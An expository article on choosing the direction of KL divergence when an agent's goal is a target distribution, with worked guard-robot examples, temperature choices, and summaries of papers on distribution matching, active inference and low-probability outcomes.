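# Choosing the direction of KL divergence when an agent's goal is a target distribution

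## Goals as target distributions and the two KL divergences

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers have since used it mostly to fit models to data. It can also help define a goal for an agent, which is any system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a robot or a game-playing program. The designer specifies a target distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the agent acts to bring the actual distribution of outcomes as close to the target as possible, as measured by KL divergence. Because KL divergence is not symmetric, swapping the two distributions generally changes its value and can change which behaviour counts as best, so the designer has to decide which distribution comes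 first.

### Rewards and targets

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, usually starts from a reward function, which gives each outcome a score. The agent maximises its average score. Suppose a robot spends each night guarding the gate, the warehouse or the roof of a factory, and its designer scores the three places 5, 4 and 1. The robot does best by guarding the gate every night, for an average of 5. Splitting its nights 50, 40 and 10 per cent averages only 4.2. Moving a night from any place to a higher-scoring one raises the average, so the robot has no reason to divide its nights unless two places tie for the top score.

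A target distribution also assigns a number to each outcome, but the number is how often that outcome should occur. With the target (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the robot should guard the gate on 50% of nights, the warehouse on 40% and the roof on 10%, so guarding the gate every night now fails to meet the goal.

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, train an agent so that the distribution of states it visits matches a target. They suggest that a roboticist could give dangerous states a small probability whatever the task. Conkey and Hermans (2020), in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, argue that distributions suit robots better than fixed goal points because a robot often has to predict its goal from noisy sensors. Ordinary goals are special cases of target distributions. A goal region becomes a uniform distribution over that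 region, and a single goal state becomes a distribution with all its probability on that state, which is the setting of *f-Policy Gradients* (2023).

There is also a safety argument for using a target distribution. *Don't argmax distribution match* (2022), a blog post on AI alignment, argues that because reward functions are imperfect, the highest-scoring outcome may well be an error in the scoring. A maximiser would pursue that outcome anyway, whereas an agent that matches a distribution gives substantial probability to all the broadly acceptable outcomes, so a mistake about the top one does less harm. The argument is intuitive rather than experimental, and matching has its own risk. If the target gives a harmful outcome a probability of 1 per cent, a perfectly matching agent causes that outcome one time in a hundred on average.

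### Outcomes, policies and the reachable set

The designer decides what counts as an outcome, and papers choose differently. Conkey and Hermans count the state in which the robot ends up. Lee and colleagues count the share of time steps the agent spends in each state during a fixed-length episode. Suppose the target for a robot is 50:40:10 across gate, warehouse and roof. If the designer counts minutes, the robot can match the target without randomness by dividing every night in those proportions. If the designer counts where each night ends, the robot has to vary where it ends up from night to night.

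A policy is the agent's rule, possibly partly random, for choosing actions from what it observes. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of each outcome, and these probabilities form the outcome distribution, q. The target distribution is p. Much of the literature on KL direction compares only the probabilities of actions in a given situation, rather than q and p. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021), for instance, examines whether the policy or the target should be the first argument of the divergence, and its target is a Boltzmann distribution, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its estimated value. Such results are useful for goals over outcomes, but two policies with similar action probabilities can still lead to very different outcomes.

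The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. The support of (0.8, 0.2, 0) is the gate and the warehouse. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, by the formula

H(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x),

where the sum runs over outcomes x. With the natural logarithm, ln, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum when all outcomes are equally likely. For three outcomes that maximum is ln 3, or about 1.099 nats; the robot's target has an entropy of about 0.943.

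The reachable set contains every outcome distribution that some available policy can produce. It is limited by the environment and by the kind of policy the designer chooses. If the door to the roof has rusted shut, for example, no policy can get the robot onto the roof on a tenth of its nights. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) gives the common example of a Gaussian policy, a single bell curve over actions, which often cannot reproduce the behaviour it should match.

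### The two directions

Forward KL puts the target first:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)].

Reverse KL puts the agent's own outcomes first:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)].

KL divergence is an average weighted by the first of its two distributions. Forward KL weights outcomes by their probability under the target, and it grows large when the agent rarely or never produces an outcome that the target includes. Reverse KL weights outcomes by how often the agent produces them, and it grows large when the agent often produces an outcome that is rare under the target. According to *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, reverse KL is the usual choice for training policies.

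Robotics papers often call reverse KL the information projection, or I-projection, and forward KL the moment projection, or M-projection. Conkey and Hermans use these terms, as do Blessing, Celik and colleagues (2023) in *Information Maximizing Curriculum*. "Projection" here means finding the member of the reachable set nearest to the target.

The letters are more misleading than the names. *TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training image generators, uses q for the target and p for the policy. Its forward KL is therefore KL(q‖p), which is reverse KL in Conkey and Hermans's notation. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) uses p for what the agent actually brings about and τ for the target. Anyone who copies a formula from one paper into another's notation can reverse the direction of the KL without noticing.

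| Work | What the agent produces | Target | Reverse KL in that notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conkey and Hermans | q | p | KL(q‖p) |
| Li and colleagues | p | q | KL(p‖q) |
| Hafner and colleagues | p | τ | KL(p‖τ) |
| Blessing and colleagues | p | p* | KL(p‖p*) |
| Lee and colleagues | ρ | p* | KL(ρ‖p*) |

Lee and colleagues also use q, for a separate model that estimates how often the agent visits each state. From here on, p is the target distribution and q is the distribution the agent produces.

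### A worked example

Suppose the guard robot's target is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), but it divides its nights among the three places in the proportions (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). Each place adds one term to each divergence.

| Place | p | q | Reverse term, q ln(q/p) | Forward term, p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3760 | −0.2350 |
| Warehouse | 0.4 | 0.15 | −0.1471 | 0.3923 |
| Roof | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.0347 | 0.0693 |
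| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.1942 | 0.2266 |

For this allocation, reverse KL is about 0.194 nats and forward KL is about 0.227. Individual terms can be negative, but the totals cannot. Nearly all of the reverse KL comes from the gate, where the robot spends too many nights. Most of the forward KL comes from the warehouse, where it spends too few.

If the robot now stops going to the roof and divides its nights as (0.8, 0.2, 0), the gate still adds 0.376 to reverse KL and the warehouse now subtracts 0.139. The roof adds nothing because its term has a weight of zero. (By convention, 0 ln 0 counts as 0.) Reverse KL is about 0.237, slightly worse than before. Forward KL is infinite, because the roof keeps its weight of 0.1 and the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.1 divided by 0. It would still be infinite if the target gave the roof one night in a million. Li and colleagues rely on this property when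 they argue that their training objective keeps a model from dropping any acceptable result.

Reverse KL is infinite when the agent sometimes produces an outcome to which the target gives zero probability, while forward KL can stay finite. Conkey and Hermans encountered this problem with goal regions, because a uniform distribution over a region is zero everywhere else and a robot with noisy motion always has some chance of ending up outside. They used the M-projection for those goals.

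The same target also shows how matching differs from maximising. Reverse KL splits into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = −Σ q(x) ln p(x) − H(q).

The first part, −Σ q(x) ln p(x), is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the agent's outcomes. Minimising it alone is the same as maximising a reward of ln p. A robot that always guards the gate has a cross-entropy of 0.693, which is lower than the 0.943 of a robot that matches the target exactly. Subtracting each robot's entropy reverses the order, because the gate-guarding robot has zero entropy and stays at 0.693, while the matching robot drops to zero. Lee and colleagues note more generally that without the entropy term the agent converges to the mode of the target, its most probable outcome. Hafner and colleagues describe the complete objective as "optimize a function but don't be too confident".

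### When the direction matters

KL divergence in either direction is never negative, and it equals zero only when q and p are identical. This is Gibbs' inequality, and it has a short proof. For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = p(x)/q(x) and average over q, and the result is

−KL(q‖p) ≤ Σ p(x) − Σ q(x) ≤ 0,

with both sums running over the support of q. Exchanging the letters gives the proof for forward KL.

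If the target p lies in the reachable set, both directions have the same unique optimum, q = p, though more than one policy may produce that distribution. A designer who knows that the agent can reach the target, and who can train it until it gets there, can use either direction. The choice is contentious only when one of these conditions fails or the target itself is a mistake.

In the first case, the agent cannot reach the target. The guard robot has only two patrol programs, which produce the distributions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

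| Patrol program | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.237 | infinite |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.315 | 0.232 |

Minimising reverse KL produces the robot that never guards the roof, while minimising forward KL produces the one that guards it four times as often as the target distribution specifies. Neither is right in general, since the first robot is useless if burglars come in by the roof and the second is a hazard if the roof is fragile. Hafner and colleagues note in passing that other divergences would bring "different solutions if the target cannot be reached", and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning* likewise finds that the choice of divergence has a large impact when an exact match is infeasible.

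If the target is wrong but the agent can reach it, minimizing either divergence leads to the same wrong distribution. The direction starts to matter when the mistake also puts the target out of reach, which happens easily. If a designer assigns zero probability to an accident that no policy can fully rule out, reverse KL is infinite for every available policy and can't distinguish a careful robot from a reckless one. Forward KL stays finite if the robot gives some probability to every outcome that the target does, but it has no term for the accident, which counts only through the probability it takes away from other outcomes.

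Training can also stop before the agent reaches the target distribution. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025), a blog post on language models, attributes the difference in behaviour between two divergences that reach zero at the same distribution to "struggles in optimization or capacity". Before the robot that ignores the roof reaches the target, the two divergences give it very different incentives. If it moves from the gate to the roof one night in a hundred, its distribution becomes (0.79, 0.2, 0.01). Forward KL falls from infinity to 0.279, and reverse KL falls from 0.237 to 0.200. Both changes are improvements, but a robot that never went to the roof would already have had a tolerable reverse KL.

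Forward KL is commonly called "mass-covering" because an agent minimizing it tends to give some probability to every outcome that the target includes. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because the agent tends to concentrate on one or a few peaks of the target and leave out the rest. Blessing and colleagues use "probability forcing" and "zero forcing" for much the same contrast. The standard illustration, which *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* reproduces, fits a single bell curve to a target with several peaks. Minimizing forward KL spreads the curve across the peaks, while minimizing reverse KL settles it on one.

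That illustration depends on the model being a single bell curve. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) likewise says that the contrast appears when the model is not expressive enough to match the target. An agent that minimises reverse KL over all possible distributions guards the gate, warehouse and roof in exactly the target proportions rather than seeking a single mode. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) says that very flexible policies, such as those built on diffusion models, may weaken both the mode-seeking and mode-covering tendencies, though it still expects the direction to affect performance.

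The labels can also mislead when the target is not fixed in advance. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the agent maximises a reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and this objective defines the target only implicitly. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the penalty then affects the target as well as the divergence. Under common settings, such as a weak penalty, both forward and reverse KL penalties tend to specify a concentrated target, so an agent that matches it perfectly will look mode-seeking whichever direction its designer picked.

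## Writing the target distribution

A designer who writes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the gate, the warehouse and the roof might be describing uncertainty about where the robot should go, the share of nights it should spend in each place, or how valuable each place is. The formulas for KL divergence are the same in every case, but the robot should not always divide its nights in those proportions. Until the designer decides what the numbers mean, there is no good basis for choosing a divergence.

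### Three readings of one target

Conkey and Hermans treat p(x) as a belief about whether state x is a goal state. Suppose an alarm goes off and a robot has time to check only one place. The evidence gives a probability of 0.5 that the burglar is at the gate, 0.4 that he is in the warehouse and 0.1 that he is on the roof. If the robot goes to the gate, it catches him half the time. If it samples its destination from p(x), it catches him with probability 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42, because the random choice sometimes sends it to a less likely place.

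People often choose in this less successful way, which psychologists call probability matching. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) gives the example of two options that are rewarded 90 and 10 per cent of the time. Subjects often pick the poorer option on about a tenth of their turns. If exactly one option is rewarded each turn, they win 82 per cent of turns, whereas always picking the better option would win 90 per cent. Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent that minimises a divergence from a target behaves this way, and that the extra exploration may be worthwhile where the odds keep changing. That may justify exploring while the odds are uncertain, but it gives the robot no reason to randomise when it has one chance to catch a burglar.

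When the target is a belief, the robot should usually try to narrow it. Conkey and Hermans simulated a robot intercepting a moving object that it could see only through noisy sensors. The robot represented its belief about the object's position as a bell curve, updated it at every step and planned towards its forecast of where the object would be. It first planned a path between two obstacles, then switched to a path around all the obstacles as new readings shifted the forecast. Its sensors grew more accurate as it approached, and its belief was much narrower by the time it reached the object at step 45, so matching the width of the early belief would have served no purpose.

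A target can also mark out a set of acceptable outcomes, and here too the spread only means that each outcome is allowed. Suppose any of ten parking bays will do, so the designer gives each a probability of 0.1. Cross-entropy is ln 10, or 2.303, for any robot that always parks in one of the ten, however often it uses each bay. Reverse KL is also 2.303 for a robot that always uses bay 3, but it falls to zero for a robot that uses all ten equally. Minimising reverse KL would therefore make the robot vary its parking, even though the designer only meant that any of the bays would do.

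The spread is part of the goal only when the designer wants the frequencies for their own sake, as with a patrol robot that has to cover every part of a factory. The robot then fails if it neglects the roof, however well it guards the gate. A target over single nights doesn't specify their order. A fixed ten-night rota with five nights at the gate, four in the warehouse and one on the roof has the right proportions, but a burglar who watches for long enough can learn which night the roof is guarded. If unpredictability matters, the designer has to write the target over whole sequences of nights, treating each sequence as one outcome.

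The remaining reading starts from a utility function u, which scores how good each outcome is, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(x) = exp(u(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(u(x)/T).

T is a positive number called the temperature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Better outcomes get higher probabilities, and how much higher depends on both the utilities and T. Because the designer chooses T, the utilities only partly determine the spread of this target.

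### Matching the target and maximising utility

Substituting this formula for p into the cross-entropy gives

−Σ q(x) ln p(x) = ln Z − E[u]/T,

where E[u] is the agent's expected utility, its average over q. The agent cannot change Z or T, so minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximising expected utility at every temperature. Subtracting the entropy, H(q), from both sides gives reverse KL:

KL(q‖p) = ln Z − (E[u] + T·H(q)) / T.

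An agent that minimises reverse KL therefore maximises E[u] + T·H(q), which means it will give up to T units of expected utility for each extra nat of entropy. Unless the designer wants to trade utility for variety at that rate, it is better to have the agent maximise the expectation of ln p.

Millidge and colleagues call maximising the expectation of ln p an "evidence objective" and minimising reverse KL a "divergence objective". They compare the two on a target made of two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4, with an agent free to produce any mixture of two bell curves. The agent's distribution collapsed to a sharp spike at the target's highest point under the evidence objective, but matched the target almost exactly under the divergence objective. The two objectives coincide only in the limit of a very sharply peaked target. The sign in their formula for turning rewards into a target should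 be checked before reuse, because they print exp(−r), which would make the worst outcome the most probable, although their text describes the reverse.

One argument from information theory seems to remove the distinction between matching and maximising. An ideal code designed for the distribution p uses −log₂ p(x) bits to describe outcome x, so probable outcomes get short descriptions. If p comes from a utility function by the formula above, a utility maximiser minimises the average description length in that code. Conversely, any p defines a utility u = ln p. The average description length is the entropy of q plus the reverse KL, measured in bits. If the agent's choices cannot change the entropy, the agent can shorten the description only by reducing the KL, so the utility maximiser is then trying to make q match p.

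An agent can usually change the entropy of its outcomes, but we can still use the argument if we add variables to the description of the outcome until its entropy is constant. Suppose a spinner points to the gate, the warehouse or the roof each night with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the robot can either follow the spinner or ignore it and go to the gate. Let the outcome include both where the robot went and what the spinner showed. The entropy of this pair is 0.943 either way, because the robot's location is either constant or a copy of the spinner result. The enlarged target keeps the old probabilities for the location and gives each spinner result a probability of one third, independently of the location.

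| Robot | Cross-entropy, location only | Reverse KL, location only | Reverse KL, location and spinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the gate | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.848 |
| Follows the spinner | 0.943 | 0 | 1.099 |

With the enlarged target, reverse KL ranks the robots in the same order as cross-entropy, with the same gap of 0.250 between them. The construction works provided the outcome records every source of randomness the robot could use. Any expected-utility maximiser is therefore minimising reverse KL to some target.

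The argument doesn't show that a maximiser matches the target its designer wrote. The robot cannot reach the enlarged target, because it cannot make the spinner land on its three results equally often. The gate-guarding robot comes as close to that target as it can, but its nights are no more varied than before. The equivalence gives no reassurance to a designer who hopes that matching will be gentler than maximising.

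Not every utility function produces a usable target. If a factory robot's utility is the number of parts it makes, with no upper limit, the sum of exp(u/T) is infinite and no value of Z turns the scores into probabilities. Differences in description length between two outcomes are still defined, so the designer can compare plans by their average score where those averages are finite, but the scores don't define how often the robot should make a thousand parts. Even when the sum is finite, multiplying every utility by ten changes the target substantially, although a utility maximiser would make the same choices.

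### Choosing the temperature

Suppose an agent can deliver a parcel in two good ways, with utilities of 10 and 9, or have an accident, with a utility of −100. At T = 1, the accident is e⁻¹¹⁰ times as likely as the best outcome, so it practically never happens. At T = 10, it is e⁻¹¹ times as likely, or about 1.7 accidents for every 100,000 occurrences of the best outcome.

| T | Best (10) | Second (9) | Worst (−100) | Expected utility of an agent that matches |
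|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 9.73 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.52 |
| 100 | 0.430 | 0.426 | 0.143 | −6.19 |

Raising T from 1 to 10 makes the two deliveries nearly equally likely and lowers expected utility by only about 0.2. At T = 100 the deliveries are hardly any closer to equal, but an agent that matches the target causes the accident one time in seven. An agent that minimises cross-entropy chooses the best outcome every time in all three rows.

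A designer can choose T by first setting a limit on the risk. For the worst outcome to be at most ε times as likely as the best, T must be no larger than the difference in their utilities divided by ln(1/ε). With a difference of 110 and a limit of one in a million, T can be at most about 8. At that value the second delivery is still 88 per cent as likely as the first, so the target keeps both variety and safety.

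This works only because the accident is so much worse than the other outcomes. Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. A temperature that makes the middle outcome half as likely as the best makes the worst a quarter as likely as the best. With these utilities, no temperature gives the middle outcome a large share and the worst almost nothing. A designer who wants that has to change the utilities or write the probabilities directly.

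The formula is also sensitive to how finely the designer divides up the outcomes. Suppose the description of the world distinguishes a million different accidents, each with a utility of −100. At T = 10, each accident is only 0.000017 times as likely as the best outcome, but together they receive about 90 per cent of the target's probability because there are so many of them. To avoid this, the designer can merge the accidents into one outcome, or multiply exp(u/T) by a reference distribution that already gives accidents a small total probability.

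### A planner that heads for the noise

Conkey and Hermans ran an experiment in which matching and maximising led to visibly different behaviour. A simulated robot had to roll a ball across a flat surface to a target location. It could choose only the ball's starting position, along a fixed line, and its initial velocity. After that, the ball's path depended on friction and chance. Part of the surface added extra noise to the ball's motion. The target distribution was a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the desired location.

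For each planner, Conkey and Hermans simulated 500 rolls, fitted a bell curve to the final positions and measured the curve's reverse KL from the target. The planner that minimised reverse KL made a single plan that sent the ball close to the noisy patch. The extra scatter widened the final positions until they roughly matched the target, giving a reverse KL of 0.796. The planner that minimised cross-entropy avoided the patch and repeatedly put the ball close to the centre, giving a reverse KL of 2.272.

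The experiment also included two planners that drew 50 goal points from the target and planned a separate shot at each, with ten rolls per shot.

| Planner | Plans | Rolls | Reverse KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises reverse KL | 1 | 500 | 0.796 |
| Minimises cross-entropy | 1 | 500 | 2.272 |
| Aims at drawn points, allowing for noise | 50 | 500 | 0.770 |
| Aims at drawn points, ignoring noise | 50 | 500 | 1.388 |

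Aiming at points drawn from the target, while allowing for noise, matched the target about as well as minimising reverse KL, although it took 50 plans. When the planner did not account for noise, some of its shots crossed the patch and scattered far from the target. A designer who wants outcomes to occur at the target's frequencies can therefore have the agent draw a goal at random and plan for it with the noise taken into account, without relying on the environment for scatter.

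Whether the 0.796 plan is better than the 2.272 plan depends on what the bell curve represents. We can't use the scores to decide, because they are computed with the same divergence that one of the planners minimised. If the designer wants balls spread across an area, as when scattering seed, the noisy plan is right. If the bell curve expresses a belief about where one hole is, or a tolerance for error, the accurate plan is right. Conkey and Hermans define their targets as beliefs, so by their definition the accurate plan is more sensible, despite its worse score.

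The formula for bell curves makes the penalty on accuracy explicit. In one dimension, if q and p share a centre and have standard deviations s and σ, then

KL(q‖p) = ln(σ/s) + s²/(2σ²) − 1/2.

The reverse KL is zero when s = σ. It is 1.81 for a robot ten times as precise as the target, and it grows without limit as the robot's precision becomes perfect. Cross-entropy falls steadily as s shrinks. For a bell-curve target, it amounts to the average squared distance from the centre, with each direction weighted by the inverse of the target's variance. Doubling the target's width in one direction makes errors in that direction count a quarter as much, as most engineers would expect of a tolerance.

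Conkey and Hermans also obtain cross-entropy from planning as inference, a framework in which a robot chooses actions by inferring which ones it would probably have taken if it had succeeded. With a fixed plan and no prior preference among actions, the framework yields cross-entropy plus any running costs. Reverse KL requires a further assumption, a prior that favours plans whose final-state distributions have high entropy. Starting from the probabilistic framework therefore does not necessarily lead to an objective that matches the target distribution.

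### Putting targets in the place of rewards

Hafner and colleagues propose that an agent's perception and actions both minimise reverse KL from a single target. Perception adjusts the agent's internal representations to fit what it has sensed, and action changes what it will sense next. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. Its most practical result for someone writing a target is that several familiar methods differ only in the factor that multiplies exp(reward).

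| Target is proportional to | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| exp(reward) alone | Expected reward plus the entropy of what it senses |
| exp(reward) × what would happen without intervention | Expected reward minus the reverse KL from that passive behaviour |
| exp(reward) × the environment's dynamics | Expected reward plus the entropy of its actions |
| exp(reward) × the agent's own distribution over what it senses | Expected reward only |

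Only the top row has a fixed target over outcomes and the entropy bonus derived above. The third row describes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which includes algorithms such as soft actor-critic. These algorithms reward an agent for varying its actions, but varied actions don't necessarily lead to varied outcomes. Hafner and colleagues note that this gives up direct control over what the agent ends up sensing, because the target includes how the environment tends to behave. A designer who wants particular frequencies of outcomes can't get them just by raising the algorithm's entropy setting.

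The last row recovers ordinary reward maximisation, but its target contains q and so changes whenever the agent's behaviour does. The entropy terms cancel only if the designer doesn't rescale the target to sum to 1. With rescaling, the divergence would be zero for any agent whose reward never varies, even one that sits on the roof every night for the lowest reward available.

Hafner and colleagues also suggest using a learned world model as the target, with task rewards optional. The agent would then settle into a "niche" where it encounters things in proportion to how well it can learn to predict them. This might produce a capable explorer, but the outcomes it seeks would depend on what the model can learn, so a designer with a definite goal still has to put that goal into the target. Hafner and colleagues also acknowledge that KL minimisation can trivially describe any system that has settled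 down, by taking its actual behaviour as the target. Describing a robot as matching a target therefore doesn't show whether the target is a good one.

Millidge and colleagues see a different advantage in divergence objectives, that they produce curiosity. When observations o depend on hidden states x that the agent doesn't know, the reverse KL between its expected observations and the target equals the average divergence that remains once the hidden state is known, minus the information that the observations are expected to give about that state. Because of this information term, which evidence objectives lack, the agent can reduce the divergence by seeking informative observations.

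However, the split does not guarantee useful exploration. The total depends only on how often the agent expects each observation, so scatter from a noisy patch of floor lowers it as much as the same scatter from an informative experiment. In Conkey and Hermans's ball example, the entropy came from noise and the agent learned nothing.

### Hard and soft goals

Active inference, a theory in neuroscience and cognitive science, already uses target distributions in place of rewards. It describes perception and action as attempts to reduce prediction error, and it represents an agent's goals as a "preference distribution" over states or observations. The agent scores each possible sequence of actions by its expected free energy. One part of this score, called risk, is the reverse KL from the agent's predicted distribution over states to its preferred one. Other parts favour plans from which the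 agent would learn something.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that how to write the preference distribution has received little attention. They compared four ways of doing it, combining two choices. The goal was either hard, with nearly all the probability on one state, or soft, with the probability spread over several states according to their distance from the goal. The agent had either a single preference distribution for every time step or "goal shaping", a separate distribution for each step that marked out a route.

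The agents moved on a grid of nine tiles, from the top left corner to the bottom right, without knowing in advance what their actions would do. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes of five steps. Each agent could consider up to 256 sequences of four moves, six of which reached the goal.

| Preference distribution | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard goal, with shaping | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
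| Soft goal, with shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft goal, no shaping | Slower still, with a sharp drop around episode 50; at the goal 15% of the time |
| Hard goal, no shaping | Similar, with a milder drop; at the goal 14.2% of the time |

The last two rows appear to show percentages of time steps, and an agent could be on the goal tile for at most one step in five. After the drop, at least 60 per cent of the agents without shaping succeeded in most episodes. With only ten agents of each kind, the difference between 15 and 14.2 per cent is too small to support a strong conclusion.

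The drop occurred because agents without shaping came to rate some failing plans above successful ones. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term. An agent makes vague predictions about plans it has rarely tried, and a vague prediction is closer in KL to a sharp target than a confident prediction of being somewhere else.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the target gives 0.92 to the goal tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. The reverse KL is 0.08 if the agent predicts it will certainly be on the goal tile, 4.61 if it predicts it will certainly be on some other tile, and 1.91 if its prediction is spread evenly over all nine. A plan that reaches the goal needs four moves, so the agent is certainly on the wrong tile after each of the first three, and the plan's total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. A plan whose results the agent can't predict at all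 totals 4 × 1.91 = 7.6, so it looks much better. With shaping, the target moves along the route with the agent, and the successful plan's total falls to about 0.3.

The agents still had some success because they chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, and the good plans together usually outweighed the bad. Trying unfamiliar plans also taught them where those plans led. The agents without shaping eventually found all six routes, while the shaped agents learned less about the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a route.

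A nine-tile grid is much simpler than a factory, but two points should carry over to larger problems. First, the q in an agent's planning objective is the agent's own prediction, so an ignorant agent can score well without bringing about the outcomes in the target. Second, a good target for the end of a task can be a poor target for the steps before it. Torresan and colleagues compare soft goals to reward functions that give frequent feedback, and goal shaping to adding intermediate rewards. They see writing a preference distribution as effectively the same task as designing a reward function.

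### Human behaviour as the target

A designer could copy a target distribution from people instead of inventing one. This proposal came up in a dispute over the free energy principle, the broader theory behind active inference. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, criticised the principle in the post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* rejects his case and compares active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which remains useful although it is not the final theory.

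A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that the framework could avoid the well-known danger that a reward-maximising agent told to end world hunger might do it by killing everyone. The designer would record how often each combination of action and outcome occurs when people make decisions in some field. These combinations would be acceptable, though perhaps not the best possible, and an agent trained to match their frequencies would behave like an average human decision-maker. To improve on human results, the designer would then train a second agent on a target with a better distribution of outcomes but the same distribution of actions, so that it had no reason to do anything drastic. The commenter conceded that some outcome distributions would be unreachable, and proposed changing the target in small steps and retraining each time.

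The second stage can work only if the agent can use the same actions at better moments. For example, a medical system might prescribe each drug exactly as often as doctors do, but cure more patients by choosing more carefully who gets it. If outcomes depended only on the action, setting how often each action occurs would also determine the outcomes, leaving nothing to improve. The limit on actions is also weaker protection than it sounds, because a system could meet it while giving each drug to the wrong patients.

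Byrnes said he generally favoured AI systems that follow human norms and act in human-typical ways, but he doubted that anyone could obtain the distribution. Most human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible. Even visible ones are hard to interpret, because a recording doesn't show whether someone moved their arm deliberately or a gust of wind pushed it. He also thought that an agent would need trial and error to understand the world better than people do. More generally, he objected to combining beliefs and desires in one framework, because an agent must update the two separately to avoid wishful thinking. This last objection applies more strongly to a single distribution that serves as both model and goal, as in Hafner and colleagues' proposal, than to Torresan and colleagues' agents, which learn their predictions and keep their preferences fixed.

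His most serious objection is that the outcomes people would most want from an advanced system, such as a new invention, have never happened, so they are missing from any record of human behaviour. If the designer gives unrecorded outcomes zero probability, a single invention makes reverse KL infinite, just as an unprecedented disaster would. To permit the invention and forbid the disaster, the designer has to assign small probabilities to things nobody has observed, and errors in those probabilities can be harmful.

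## Pricing low-probability outcomes

Errors in very small target probabilities do different harm under the two directions of KL divergence. Each direction gives one kind of mistake an infinite penalty and another almost none, and switching direction reverses which mistake gets which penalty.

### The cost of a single outcome

The terms of a KL divergence can be negative, which makes it hard to say what one outcome costs. A small rearrangement solves this. Because p and q each sum to 1, adding p(x) − q(x) to every reverse term and q(x) − p(x) to every forward term leaves the totals unchanged and makes each term zero or positive:

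reverse cost of x = q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] − q(x) + p(x)

forward cost of x = p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] − p(x) + q(x).

Suppose the guard robot's designer forbids fires by giving them a target probability of zero, and the robot starts a fire on a share δ of its nights. Reverse KL is then infinite for any δ above zero, while the fires add only δ to forward KL. If the robot divides its other nights in the target's proportions, its total forward KL is −ln(1 − δ), or 0.01005 when it starts a fire one night in a hundred.

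Suppose the target gives fires a probability of 0.001 and the robot never starts one. Reverse KL is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, so the robot loses almost nothing by avoiding fires. Forward KL is infinite, so an agent that minimises it has to start a fire sometimes.

Textbooks call reverse KL "zero-forcing" because the agent must give zero probability to any outcome that has zero probability under the target. They call forward KL "zero-avoiding" because the agent must give some probability to every outcome that has nonzero probability under the target. Both names describe exact zeros, and when a probability is only close to zero, the penalty is finite and often small.

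| Target probability of a fire | How often the robot starts one | Reverse cost | Forward cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.010 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | infinite |

A robot that minimises forward KL can avoid the infinite divergence in the bottom row by starting a fire on one night in a million, which brings the divergence down to only 0.006 nats. Starting fires more often would reduce it little further.

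### A small probability is not a prohibition

A designer might expect a target probability of one in a million to work as a ban. To see what it does, treat the night as having two outcomes, fire and no fire, and suppose the robot starts a fire 1 per cent of the time. Its reverse KL is

0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.0921 − 0.0099 = 0.082 nats.

The robot starts fires ten thousand times as often as the target specifies, but its reverse KL is less than half that of a robot that never starts fires and divides its nights (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) instead of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The second robot's reverse KL is 0.194. If those are the only two robots available, minimising reverse KL selects the one that starts fires. Minimising forward KL also selects it, because its forward KL is 0.010 and the safe robot's is infinite.

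Lowering the target probability helps very slowly, because it enters through a logarithm.

| Target probability of a fire | Reverse KL if the robot starts one on 1% of nights |
|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.151 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.220 |
| 0 | infinite |

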